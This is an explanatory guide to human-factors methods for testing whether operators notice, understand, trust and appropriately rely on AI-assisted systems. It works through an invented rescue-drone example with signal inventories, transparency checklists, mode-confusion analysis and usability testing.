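# Testing whether operators understand what an AI system is deciding, and measuring their trust in it

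## What is being tested: signals, understanding, trust and reliance

In an AI-assisted system, an AI component recommends, decides or acts on part of a task for which a person remains responsible. That person, the operator, can accept, correct or stop what the system does. Examples include a pilot supervising an autopilot and an airport screener whose software marks suspicious bags. Engineers can test the AI component alone by running it on cases with known answers, but this leaves out the operator, who may miss what the system is doing, misread it, ignore its good advice or follow its bad advice. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, test for these failures. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of their methods, dates serious empirical work on trust in automation to studies by Muir in the 1980s and by Lee and Moray in the early 1990s.

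Operators can rely on automation too much or too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. The paper also describes paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Human factors researchers call inappropriate reliance on automation "misuse" and the rejection of capable automation "disuse".

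### The search drone and the five questions

The following invented example is used throughout. A mountain rescue team uses a drone to look for missing people. The drone chooses its own route and changes mode by itself. In search mode, it flies low and photographs the ground in detail. When the battery runs low, it switches to sweep mode, flying higher and faster and taking coarser pictures. The drone flags any image that may show a person. An operator then either accepts the flag, which sends out a ground party, or rejects it.

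Suppose the drone goes into sweep mode at ten past three over a wooded slope. A tester can ask five questions.

- Was the decision signalled? A signal is anything in the interface that tells the operator what the system has decided, is doing or is about to do.
- Did the operator notice the signal?
- Did the operator understand it?
- Did the operator trust the system?
- Did the operator rely on the system when that was right, and only then?

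Any one of these can go wrong while the rest go well. If the display doesn't show the mode change at ten past three, an operator with two years' experience may still see the ground scrolling faster in the video, work out that the mode has changed, and check the flags more carefully. Because nothing bad happens, a tester who looked only at the result would pass the interface, even though a newcomer would have missed the change.

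An operator has a flagged image open when the word SWEEP appears in a corner of the screen, and she doesn't see it. She could explain what sweep mode does, and her trust in the drone is about right. The next three flags happen to be genuine, so accepting them does no harm. Another operator sees the word but thinks it means a more thorough search. He still accepts genuine flags and rejects false ones, because he judges each image by eye. His mistake comes to light only when he marks the slope as searched.

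Trust and reliance can also diverge. An operator who has heard about a colleague's trouble with the drone may distrust it and yet rightly accept its flags, because forty are waiting and he has no other way to cover the ground. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), a paper for the people who test American military systems, describes this pattern: overloaded operators rely on a system mostly because they cannot handle more work, not because they trust it. Lee and See describe the opposite case, in which operators trust the automation and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. If accepting a flag takes six steps and a radio call, an operator who trusts the drone will still let some good flags lapse.

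Several of these invented operators did well by luck, and a test should leave less room for that. Testers therefore use seeded errors, which are AI mistakes deliberately placed in a scenario to see whether the operator catches them. They also use probes, which are questions asked during the task, such as "Which mode is the drone in?", and score the answers against what was true at that moment.

### Mental models, situation awareness and transparency

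An operator can understand how the drone works in general and still not know what it is doing now. Her mental model is her working idea of how the drone behaves, which she uses to predict what it will do. It might include, for example, that a low battery triggers sweep mode and that sweep mode produces coarse pictures. Knowing what the drone is doing now is part of situation awareness.

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report on research needs for military teams of people and AI, adopts Mica Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness, which has three levels. Perception is seeing the word SWEEP and the battery reading. Comprehension is knowing what they mean, here that the pictures may now miss someone lying under a tree. Projection is anticipating what comes next, for instance that the drone will turn for home in eight minutes and leave the north gully unsearched. An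 operator can have perception without comprehension, or both without projection, so one probe about the current mode reveals little about the operator's overall awareness. Situation awareness in this sense covers the state of the AI as well as the state of the mountain. *Human-AI Teaming* cites a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. This is good evidence that the link exists, but the count doesn't show how often other researchers looked for it and failed to find it.

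Mental models change slowly and situation awareness has to change by the minute, but the two depend on each other. An operator who has no model of what sweep mode does cannot interpret the word "sweep" on the screen. The National Academies expect that operators will find it harder to rely on a slowly changing mental model when the AI keeps learning. After a software update, the drone may behave in ways the operator's training did not cover, and the operator then needs more help from the display.

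Transparency is the degree to which an operator can learn from the system what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. An explanation is narrower, a reason the system gives for one particular output or action. A mode label and a line on the map showing the planned route make the drone more transparent. A note under a flagged image reading "red fabric, heat source" is an explanation. A drone could explain every flag well and still hide the fact that it had gone into sweep mode. The National Academies' committee draws the line by time. What it calls display transparency gives a real-time understanding of the system's actions, while explainability looks backward to the reasoning behind them. (The committee files both under the general heading of transparency.)

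The committee thinks that operators short of time will decide mainly on what the display shows them, and that explanations will mostly improve their mental models for the next occasion. It also reports that some researchers disagree. They think operators in demanding military work will be too busy to review the AI's behaviour as it happens, so they must get this information beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in a debriefing. The disagreement is unresolved, and it affects whether a tester should look for understanding during the flight or before and after it.

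### What researchers mean by trust

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The National Academies also use this definition. Razin and Alexander define trust as a state that the trusting person creates, in which the trusted party receives power over some of that person's goals. The person must also believe that they could not have achieved those goals better on their own.

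The same operator can count as trusting a system under one of these definitions but not another. For example, a veteran searcher may expect the drone to help but be sure that he would do better with binoculars from the ridge. He trusts the drone to some degree under Lee and See's definition, but not under Razin and Alexander's, because he believes he is the better searcher and does not want to hand the search over.

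Razin and Alexander count more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology and more than sixty proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems. Researchers disagree about, among other things, what kind of thing trust is. Lee and See collect definitions of it as an expectation, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party (the most cited definition, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995), and as the state of risk that results from acting. They organise these using a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. This distinction is useful to testers because, if trust were behaviour, a count of accepted flags would measure it, and the overloaded operator with forty flags waiting would be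 classed as trusting the system.

Researchers also differ over which qualities trust depends on. Lee and See name the system's performance, its process (whether its way of working suits the situation) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Razin and Alexander name capability, integrity and benevolence (an expectation that the trusted party supports one's goal). Integrity and benevolence fit people better than drones, and *Measurement of Trust in Automation* cautions that people may not see some machines as having these qualities.

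Researchers differ on how understanding relates to trust. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe staged accounts of trust that begin with an accurate mental model, which would make trust depend on understanding. Lee and See say that trust guides reliance when the automation is too complex for anyone to understand completely. Both could be true of different operators, or of one operator at different times. Some researchers also hold that a person can trust and distrust the same system at once. If so, a single scale from low to high cannot describe both.

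For testing, it is enough to define trust as the operator's belief that the system can be depended on when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. "Belief" here covers what Lee and See divide into belief and attitude. Testers need to distinguish this belief from reliance, which is the operator's act of using or following the system.

### Why the aim is calibrated trust

Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves to be depended on. It is a property of the system, but Razin and Alexander stress that it changes with the goal, the surroundings and the level of risk. The same drone may deserve a great deal of trust over open moor and very little over forest. Calibration is how closely the operator's trust or reliance matches the system's actual performance across such conditions. Other names for it include appropriate, warranted and justified trust, which Mehrotra et al. (2024)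 list among the keywords of their systematic review.

Nobody can judge an operator's trust in a system without measuring how often the system is right. Suppose 90 of every 100 flags from a search drone really show a person over moor, but only 30 do under trees, and an operator accepts 80 of every 100 in both places. She has rejected at least 10 genuine flags over moor and sent ground parties to at least 50 false ones under trees. Yet she accepted flags at the same rate in both places, and perhaps gave the same answer when a tester asked how far she trusted the drone. Whether 50 wasted trips are too many depends on how serious a wasted trip is compared with a missed person, which the rescue team has to settle before the test begins.

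Lee and See add two finer measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how sharply trust separates different levels of capability. An operator who rates her trust at 5 out of 7 over moor and 4 under trees has poor resolution, because the drone's performance falls much further than her trust does. Specificity is whether an operator trusts the right parts of the system at the right times. For example, she might trust the route planning but doubt the flags, or doubt the flags only while the fog lasts. These measures are often easier to apply than calibration. A tester can see whether trust falls when performance does, but can hardly say that 5 out of 7 "equals" 90 per cent, because a questionnaire score and a hit rate have no common unit.

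A high level of trust does not by itself show that a system is good or that an operator is careless. Razin and Alexander point out that if engineers make a poor system more transparent, operators will trust it less. That is the correct result, but a programme that aimed at maximum trust would record it as a failure. They also observe that vendors generally have an interest in maximum trust, which testers should not share. Too much trust can do grave harm. They describe Patriot missile crews who had been trained to trust their system and who, in 2003, failed to stop it shooting down two allied aircraft. But trusting people are not always inattentive. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high for complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability was constant, while the others detected 18.7 per cent.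 This is one experiment, and it measured a general disposition rather than trust in the particular machine, but it is a reason not to infer over-trust from a high score alone.

Calibrated trust is not enough on its own. An operator who ignores a useless search drone is perfectly calibrated, but the drone still doesn't help find anyone. Testers have to check that the system is good at the job the operator thinks it is doing, as well as that the operator's trust fits it. Razin and Alexander give the example of a system that is 93 per cent accurate at something other than what the operator needs. Such a system is unsuitable despite its accuracy. They also want testers to repeat the assessment as the system learns or drifts, since trust that fitted the old version may not fit the new one.

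### Usability, and the evidence for each question

These tests are in addition to ordinary usability testing. The standard definition of usability is in the International Organization for Standardization's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), which it reviewed and confirmed in 2023. Usability is the extent to which particular users, in a particular context, can achieve particular goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness means accuracy and completeness, efficiency is the resources used relative to the results, and satisfaction is how far the user's responses meet their needs and expectations. On this definition usability is an outcome of use, so a drone's usability can only be judged for a particular operator and search.

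The result of a usability test depends heavily on how testers word the goal. An operator who accepts all forty flags in five minutes and enjoys it has had a usable system if the goal is "deal with forty flags", but she may have failed if the goal is "find the missing walker". ISO's definition allows for the harder goal, but it treats avoidance of harm as a separate outcome and does not count a system malfunction as a use error. A tester who logs only use errors would therefore not record a false flag. The National Academies accordingly want the traditional concerns of usability extended so that users can see where the AI's competence ends.

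No single method answers all five questions. Razin and Alexander advise testers to combine trust surveys with behavioural and physiological measures, because surveys measure only what a person is conscious of. The main kinds of evidence are as follows.

| Kind of evidence | Questions it can answer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of the interface | Signalled | No operator takes part |
| Usability sessions | Signalled, noticed; understood in part | Remarks and hesitations give only hints of trust and reliance |
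| Probes and other tests of understanding | Noticed, understood | A correct answer does not guarantee correct reliance |
| Controlled experiments | Any of the five, depending on the measures chosen | Stakes and surroundings are usually artificial |
| Questionnaires | Trusted | Feeling that one understood is no proof of having understood |
| Records of behaviour | Relied on when right | Testers must know the correct answer, and the operator's reasons stay hidden |
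| Field trials | Relied on when right, in real conditions; others if testers add probes or questionnaires | The truth is often hard to establish |

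## Inspecting the interface for missing or unclear signals

Testers can check an interface for missing or unclear signals before any operator uses it. They can compare the decisions the AI is able to make with what appears on the screen, and look for decisions that the screen doesn't show or that look the same as another decision. They can start with just a written specification or a mock-up, while the design is still easy to change.

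### The signal inventory

The tester lists every decision, action and change of mode the AI can make. For each one, the tester records whether the interface signals it, where, how early and how noticeably, and whether the operator can still intervene. The list should come from the engineers' specification, because a tester who builds it by watching the screen will find only the decisions the screen shows. Part of the list for the search drone might look like this:

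| What the drone does | Signal, and where | How early | How noticeable | Can the operator still intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the next leg of its route | Line on the map | Two minutes ahead | Clear, unless a flagged image covers the map | Yes, by redrawing the line |
| Changes from search to sweep mode | The word SWEEP in a corner of the screen | At the moment of change | Small and silent | Yes, by ordering search mode again, at a cost in battery |
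| Flags an image | New entry in the queue, with a chime | Seconds after taking the picture | Clear, until many flags arrive together | Yes, by rejecting the flag |
| Passes over an image without flagging it | None | No notice | Invisible | Only by going through the stored pictures later |
| Turns for home | The word RETURN in the same corner | As it turns | Small and silent | No, the drone ignores the "hold" command |

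The row for passed-over images is the easiest to forget because nothing seems to happen, but passing over an image is how the drone would miss the lost walker. The team may still decide not to signal every such image, since there will be thousands, and could instead shade the parts of the map where the pictures are poor. The drone signals its turn for home too late to be of much use. With eight minutes' warning, the operator could have sent it to the north gully first.

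Changes that the AI makes without a command from the operator deserve the closest look. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, describes a list of about 15 design features that Leveson and her colleagues consider likely to cause mode errors. One is the "indirect" mode change, which happens without explicit operator input. Both of the drone's mode changes in the table are indirect.

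The noticeability column is the weakest part of the inventory because it records the tester's guess. The tester knows that a word is about to appear in the corner and looks for it, whereas the operator may be studying a photograph of a red jacket. Only a test with operators can show whether they notice the word.

### Expert review

Specialists can also judge whether the existing signals are clear. In a heuristic evaluation, several evaluators compare the interface with a short list of design principles, or heuristics. DePaul University's *Heuristic Evaluation*, a brief guide to the method, suggests three or four evaluators. They establish who the users are and where they work, apply the heuristics independently, and then pool and prioritize their findings.

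In *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*, Nielsen and Molich (1990) tested the method in four experiments with people who were not usability experts. Their nine heuristics included "provide feedback", "be consistent" and "prevent errors". The average evaluator found 51 per cent of the known problems in a Danish system for looking up information on screen, 38 per cent in a design for a telephone directory service, and 26 and 20 per cent in two telephone services that read their menus aloud. One of these last two, which gave bus information in Copenhagen, moved callers from a submenu to the main menu without a pause or any other indication, and 38 per cent of the evaluators failed to report this unsignalled change of mode.

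According to Nielsen and Molich, the results for the spoken services were poor because each message is gone as soon as the system says it, so evaluators cannot study it at leisure. Reviewers of a drone that announced its modes by voice would have the same trouble.

Pooling evaluators' findings helps because they miss different problems. Some who found few problems found hard ones, and some who found many missed easy ones. Suppose five evaluators work separately, each finds 26 per cent of the problems, and every problem is equally easy to find. Together they would find 1 − 0.74⁵, or about 78 per cent. Real problems differ in difficulty, so five people will usually find fewer. Nielsen and Molich report that groups of three to five did "rather well". However, they did not check their list of problems against the difficulties actual users had, and they advise developers to add sessions in which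 users think aloud.

A cognitive walkthrough follows a task step by step. The evaluators choose a representative task, write down the actions it requires, and ask four questions about each action. DePaul University's *Cognitive Walkthrough* takes the questions from Wharton and colleagues:

- Will the user try to achieve the right effect?
- Will the user notice that the correct action is available?
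- Will the user associate that action with the effect?
- After the action, will the user see progress towards the goal?

These questions suit software that acts only in response to its user. The drone acts unprompted, so the evaluators need to include its actions in the sequence as well as the operator's. Suppose the task is to search the whole wooded slope, and the drone switches to sweep mode halfway up. The operator should now mark the upper half for a second pass. The evaluators may agree that the button for this is visible and well labelled, and that the map shades the marked area at once. But the operator will only try to mark the area if he knows that the mode has changed and that sweep pictures can miss someone under a tree. If a flagged image fills most of his screen and the only signal of the mode change is a small word in the corner, the evaluators will struggle to explain how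 he would know, and the walkthrough will fail at its first question.

### Guidelines made for AI

Ordinary heuristics fit AI imperfectly. Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) point out in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* that AI systems often break the principle of consistency, because they react to differences that users cannot see and change as they learn. Errors are also so common that designers cannot reliably prevent them. The paper proposes 18 guidelines, grouped by whether they apply at first use, during interaction, when the system is wrong, or over time. An evaluator applying them to the drone would check whether the interface shows how often the drone's flags are wrong and why it flagged a particular image. Other guidelines cover how easily the operator can correct the drone, what it does when uncertain, and whether it notifies the team when an update changes what it can do.

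The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, began with 168 candidate guidelines from industry, public articles and scholarly papers. Three of the researchers grouped these into 35 concepts. They cut the list to 20 by dropping concepts that were too vague to design for (such as "build trust"), too closely tied to one kind of product, or not specific to AI. Eleven members of the team tried out the 20 guidelines on 13 products and features, and merged, split and removed them until they had 18.

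Next, 49 practitioners of interface design and research looked for examples of each guideline in 20 popular products, including navigation apps, email services and voice assistants. After removing duplicates and correcting misreadings, the researchers had 313 cases in which a product followed a guideline, 277 in which it violated one, and 89 that were neutral. In another 106, the practitioners judged that the guideline did not apply. Violations were especially common for the guidelines on showing how well the system works and why it did what it did. Finally, 11 experts compared nine reworded guidelines with the earlier versions and preferred the new wording for all but one.

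Practitioners can recognise these guidelines in a range of consumer products, but the study did not measure whether people understood a product better when it followed them. The study recruited its participants through one large software company's mailing lists, though 11 were interns from various universities. Amershi and colleagues say that high-risk areas such as semi-autonomous vehicles and robot-assisted surgery may need their own guidelines. Microsoft's web page *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* provides design examples and a workbook for deciding which of the existing guidelines to apply first.

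In 20 cases in the study, a participant marked a guideline as "does not apply" when the product had violated it. One participant did this for an autocomplete feature because it had no settings to change. Even people trained in interface design can assume a guideline doesn't apply because the feature it calls for is missing, which is a good reason to draw up the inventory before the expert review.

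The guidelines also don't directly cover whether the interface shows what the AI is currently doing. A reviewer could stretch the guideline on showing information relevant to the user's current task to cover this, but another reviewer could follow all 18 and pass a drone that has no mode label. Nielsen's later list of general heuristics, which DePaul University reproduces, begins with the visibility of system status, so reviewers should use both lists.

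### Three levels of transparency

A checklist from the US Army Research Laboratory covers the AI's current state more fully. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines transparency as how well an interface helps an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. The idea of three levels comes from Endsley's account of situation awareness. Unlike Endsley's levels, which describe what the operator knows, the paper's levels describe what the interface provides, so testers can check them with no operator present.

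Here is how the drone's change to sweep mode would fare:

- **Level 1, current state, goals and proposed actions.** The display shows the word SWEEP and the planned route, so it largely passes.
- **Level 2, reasoning and constraints.** The display shows the battery level but nothing that connects it with the change of mode. An operator who does not already know the rule cannot learn it here.
- **Level 3, projected outcomes and their uncertainty.** The display shows nothing. It could show that the drone will turn for home in eight minutes, that the north gully will remain unsearched, and that the drone is now more likely to miss a person under trees.

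A gap at one level may be acceptable. Chen and colleagues say that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning. They also expect workload to rise as the display gives operators more to read, although the system can offset some of this by working out the projections itself. Reviewers can therefore use the checklist to find what is missing, but not to decide what to add. To decide that, researchers run experiments that vary the levels and measure how operators perform.

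### Searching for mode confusion

An interface may have a signal for every mode and still mislead operators if it uses the same signal for modes in which the system responds differently. Operators may then experience mode confusion, in which they assume the system is in a different mode from the one it is in. Analysts can check for this formally by describing the system as a state machine, which lists the states it can be in and the events that move it between them. They describe the operator's understanding of the system in the same way, then run both models through every possible sequence of events to find where they differ.

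Suppose the drone's designers tidy up the screen by replacing all the mode labels with the word "Auto". The drone's modes include Sweep, Inspect (circling low over a possible find) and Return (flying home). The "hold" command makes the drone hover in Sweep or Inspect but has no effect in Return. When the battery runs low, the drone switches to Return from any other state. The screen shows "Auto" in all three modes and while the drone hovers.

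The drone has four states: Sweep, Inspect, Return and Hovering. An operator who only ever sees "Auto" might well think it has two, flying and hovering, and that "hold" always takes it from flying to hovering. Her understanding matches the drone's actual behavior as long as she thinks it is hovering when it is hovering and only then.

| Event | What the drone is doing | What the operator thinks it is doing | Do they agree? |
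|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Sweep | Flying | Yes |
| Battery runs low | Return | Flying | Yes |
| Operator gives "hold" command | Return | Hovering | No |

She now believes that the drone is waiting above the gully to guide a ground party, but it is flying home. The search also finds a case with the order reversed, in which she gives the "hold" command in Sweep and the drone hovers, but then the battery runs low and the drone leaves while she still thinks it is there. Making "hold" work in Return would fix only the case in the table. Showing the true mode and greying out the "hold" button in Return would fix both, provided she looks at the display. Her idea of how the drone works leaves out Inspect, but "hold" works there as she expects, so for this purpose she doesn't need to distinguish it from Sweep.

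Testers can do a simpler version of this check on paper. They group all the states in which the display looks the same, then check whether any command has different effects within a group. If one does, even an operator who knows the drone perfectly cannot predict from the display what the command will do. Rushby reports that Degani and Heymann described such a case in an autopilot of the time.

Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. A captain told the autopilot of an MD-88 to climb to 5,000 feet and stop there. As the aircraft neared that altitude, the autopilot began to level off, which disarmed the instruction to stop. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This made the autopilot resume climbing with no altitude limit, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet only after he intervened. The only sign of danger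 was that one window on the display had gone blank.

To analyse this, Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, its climbing mode and whether the limit was armed. He gave his imagined pilot a simpler model, in which the limit, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. A program called Murφ, which tries every sequence of events, found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds. Leveson and Palmer had already found the fault by hand and suggested a repair. When Rushby added the repair to his model, the program found that it created a new divergence. He dealt with that, and the program found another. After one more change, it searched all seven remaining states without finding an error.

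The argument for this method is coverage, since test pilots can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Rushby says that, in the design of hardware and communication protocols, a complete search of a simplified model generally finds more faults than a partial search of the real system. But he does not claim that his model matched the real autopilot or that his imagined pilot matched any particular person. The result shows that a design could surprise a reasonable pilot, but not how often that would happen.

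He also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the limit could flip at any moment, and added a light that shows whether the limit is armed. With the light, the program found no errors as long as the pilot read it before every action, an assumption the program cannot test. Rushby acknowledges that the approach does not address excessive demands on an operator's attention.

Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu review the use of formal methods to find potential mode confusion and to check usability and safety properties. One such method, model checking, exhaustively searches a system's possible states, but quantities such as altitude and speed can produce more states than a program can search. Rushby avoided this by recording only whether the aircraft was near its target altitude, but such shortcuts don't suit every system. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*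 examines the Tarom 381 incident, in which an Airbus's automatic speed protection led to an automation surprise. It shows that model checking alone has difficulty with such systems, and combines it with simulation to address this.

### Systems without a short list of states

These methods work best when someone can write down what the AI may do. If the drone followed written rules, its engineers could quickly list its modes. But if it had learned to fly from records of past searches, it might produce only a continuous stream of headings and heights, with no modes to list.

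AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps towards a goal, often using other software, are even harder to inspect. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) contrast them with older planning programs, which worked with predefined states and a list of possible actions. An agent chooses and revises its steps as it goes. It may also behave differently between sessions because a developer has updated the model or given it new tools, or because its memory has changed. The paper makes a conceptual argument and doesn't test an interface, but if it is right, any inventory of an agent's behaviour will be incomplete from the start and will go out of date.

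A partial inventory is still possible. Suppose the rescue team lets an agent coordinate the whole search. Nobody can list every plan it might make, but the team can list the actions it has permission to take, such as redirecting the drone, messaging a ground party or closing a search area. Each action can have a row in the table, with the usual entries for notice and intervention. The table would show that the agent can close an area without alerting anyone. It would not show a bad plan whose steps each look harmless and have a clear signal, and the team would have to update the table whenever the agent gained a new tool.

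Explanations from agents need particular care because, as Lou and colleagues warn, agents produce fluent rationales whose basis is hard to establish. If the agent closes the north gully and displays the reason "already searched at high resolution", a reviewer working through Chen's levels would mark level 2 as met. But the drone may have crossed the gully in sweep mode, which the reviewer would discover only by checking the flight log.

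## Usability sessions, and what changes when the system makes decisions

Testers have to watch operators to learn whether they notice a small word in the corner of a screen, and a usability session is usually the cheapest way to do that. One operator at a time does realistic work with the system while a facilitator observes, and the two discuss it afterwards. Designers developed these sessions for products that act only on instructions, such as word processors and ticket machines. Most of the method also works for a drone that changes mode by itself, but a tester who runs the standard session unchanged will learn how pleasant the drone is to work with and very little about whether operators catch its mistakes.

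### An ordinary session

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and its *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) gives manufacturers detailed advice on running sessions. Much of that advice would work equally well for the rescue team.

The facilitator recruits people who resemble the future operators, which rules out the engineers who built the drone. The FDA allows a manufacturer's employees to take part in early sessions, but warns that they may know the product too well or hesitate to criticise it. Participants get the same training as real operators, then wait an hour or a few days before the test so that it allows for forgetting.

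The tasks should sound like real work, such as "A walker has been missing since noon; search this slope and send a party to anyone you find." "Find out which mode the drone is in" is a poor task because it tells the participant where to look. Before the session, the team writes down what counts as success. During it, the facilitator records whether the participant completes each task, what errors they make and how long they take. FDA also recommends that the facilitator note hesitations, repeated attempts and "close calls", in which someone makes a mistake and recovers before it does harm. It considers time a meaningful measure only where speed matters to the patient. In the mountain search, speed matters a great deal when answering a flag but hardly at all when shading in the map.

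In many sessions participants think aloud as they work. A participant who mutters "it's going faster, is that the wind?" is guessing at why the system sped up, which an error count wouldn't show. An interview follows, starting with open questions about the system as a whole and then covering each error the facilitator saw ("What happened? How did that happen?"). Participants and observers often explain the same error differently, and some participants don't know they made one.

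The FDA distinguishes formative evaluation, which designers use to find and fix problems while they can still change the design, from validation testing, which shows whether people can use the finished product without serious errors. Many of the techniques suit one purpose better than the other.

### Standard ratings

At the end of a session, participants usually fill in a short questionnaire. The best known is the System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke published in 1996. It has ten statements, and people mark their agreement with each from 1 to 5. The odd-numbered statements are favourable ("I thought the system was easy to use") and the even-numbered ones unfavourable ("I found the system unnecessarily complex"). The tester subtracts 1 from each odd-numbered answer, subtracts each even-numbered answer from 5, adds up the ten results and multiplies by 2.5. Here is how one volunteer's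 answers about the drone would work out:

| Statements | Answers | Points | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 (favourable) | 4, 4, 4, 5, 4 | 3, 3, 3, 4, 3 | 16 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 (unfavourable) | 2, 1, 2, 2, 1 | 3, 4, 3, 3, 4 | 17 |

The total is 33, and 33 × 2.5 gives a score of 82.5. Scores run from 0 to 100 but are not percentages. The average product scores about 68, so the volunteer likes the drone.

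UMUX-Lite is shorter still, with one statement that the system's capabilities meet the user's requirements and another that it is easy to use. Answers are usually on a seven-point scale. The tester adds the two answers, subtracts 2 and multiplies by 100/12, so two answers of 6 give about 83. The first statement needs care with an AI-assisted system, because an operator may agree with it only because she misunderstands the system. For example, an operator who mistakes sweep mode for an especially thorough search will agree that the drone meets her requirements.

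Many testers measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. The operator rates six items from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance (where a high number means doing badly). In the full version, she also compares the items in all fifteen possible pairs, each time picking the one that contributed more to her workload. An item's weight is the number of times she picks it. Suppose she rates mental demand 70, time pressure 80, effort 60, frustration 50, performance 30 and physical demand 10. The plain average is 50. If her weights in that order are 4, 5, 2, 1, 3 and 0, the weighted average is 940/15, or about 63. It is higher because she gave the most weight to the two items she rated highest.

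Test pilots have their own rating scales. On the Bedford scale, which Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) reproduces, the pilot answers a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the workload was tolerable for the task, that lead to a rating from 1 to 10. According to the magazine, the steps on such scales are not equal in size, so a 6 is not twice a 3, and pilots' ratings reflect the pilot's skill and judgement as well as the machine's behaviour. It also says that nobody has yet developed a rating scale specifically for testing aircraft with AI.

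A low workload score is ambiguous when the system makes decisions. An operator who checks every flag against the terrain will report more mental demand than one who accepts them all. If the score falls after a redesign, the tester needs to find out whether checking became easier or operators stopped doing it.

### How many operators, and why rare failures escape

Small sessions can find a surprising number of problems. Suppose each participant has a probability *p* of running into a certain problem. One participant misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent participants all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them reveals it is therefore

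1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

This is the same calculation that gave 78 per cent for five expert reviewers in the previous section, now applied to operators. Nielsen and Landauer estimated in 1993 that *p* averaged 0.31 across a set of software projects. At that value, five users reveal 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 per cent, of problems, which is the source of the popular advice to test with five people. If *p* is 0.05, five users reveal only about 23 per cent, and it takes 36 users to reveal 84 per cent.

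FDA says such estimates assume that *p* is known, fixed and the same for every participant, and that problems don't affect one another. It says none of these assumptions holds in the real world. It puts more weight on a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, in which 60 people with varied experience used one piece of software. Faulkner drew 100 samples of each size from the 60. Samples of five revealed 86 per cent of the known problems on average, close to the formula's figure, but the worst sample revealed only 55 per cent. Samples of 15 averaged 97 per cent, and none revealed less than 90 per cent. The known problems were only those that turned up in the test, though, so the percentages don't account for problems too rare to affect any of the 60.

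Most of an AI system's dangerous failures are rare, and a session reveals one only if the AI fails and the operator is then misled by it. Suppose that on one flight in 50 the drone goes into sweep mode but labels its pictures as high-resolution, and that half of all operators would then wrongly mark the slope as searched. The chance of seeing this on any one flight is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 per cent. Five operators flying once each have about a 5 per cent chance of revealing it, and fifteen have a 14 per cent chance. The team would need more than 180 operators to reach 84 per cent.

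If the testers seed the error by making the drone mislabel its pictures on every test flight, *p* rises from 0.01 to 0.5, and five operators will reveal the problem 97 times in 100. The test then no longer shows how often the drone makes the mistake, so the engineers have to find that out by running the drone alone over many flights. Seeding also doesn't help with failures that nobody thought of.

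Even if all 15 operators in a test catch the seeded error, as many as 18 per cent of all operators could still miss it (the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval). FDA treats validation testing as mainly qualitative for this kind of reason. The purpose is to find which part of the interface led someone into an error, and FDA sets no pass mark for error rates.

### Planning a session around a system that decides

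An ordinary test plan is written for a product that behaves the same way for everyone. A drone that has learned its routes from past searches may fly up the gully for one volunteer and along the ridge for the next, and the second may finish eight minutes sooner because of the route. Testers can record one flight and replay it to everybody, which works well for judging flags but badly for anything the operator can influence, since the recording no longer applies once she redraws the route. For those tasks the team has to let the drone fly (or simulate it) and judge each operator against what was right on that particular flight. The team also has to record which software was running. In the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), FDA asks manufacturers of medical AI to describe in their study plans how they will record the version or state of the device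 for each patient, and to explain any difference between the model tested and the model released.

Some tasks should end with the operator overruling the system. For example, the drone might propose a route that skips the north gully just after the operator has heard over the radio that the walker's phone last connected there. To complete the task, the operator must redraw the route. Under a conventional test plan, an operator who accepted the proposed route would count as quick and error-free.

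The wording of the team's plan affects what counts as a use error. Like ISO, FDA excludes results caused solely by device failure, but its definition covers an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected. If the plan says that operators are expected to catch proposals that contradict a radio message, accepting one is a use error, and the team will look for its cause in the screen or the training.

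Seeded errors have to be fair and relatively rare. An error is fair if something on the screen or in the briefing would let an attentive operator spot it; otherwise the test measures luck. If every second proposal is bad, volunteers will soon realise that the session is about catching errors and become far more suspicious than they would be during ordinary work. The plan also needs plenty of cases in which the drone is right but looks wrong, because otherwise an operator who overrules everything would get full marks.

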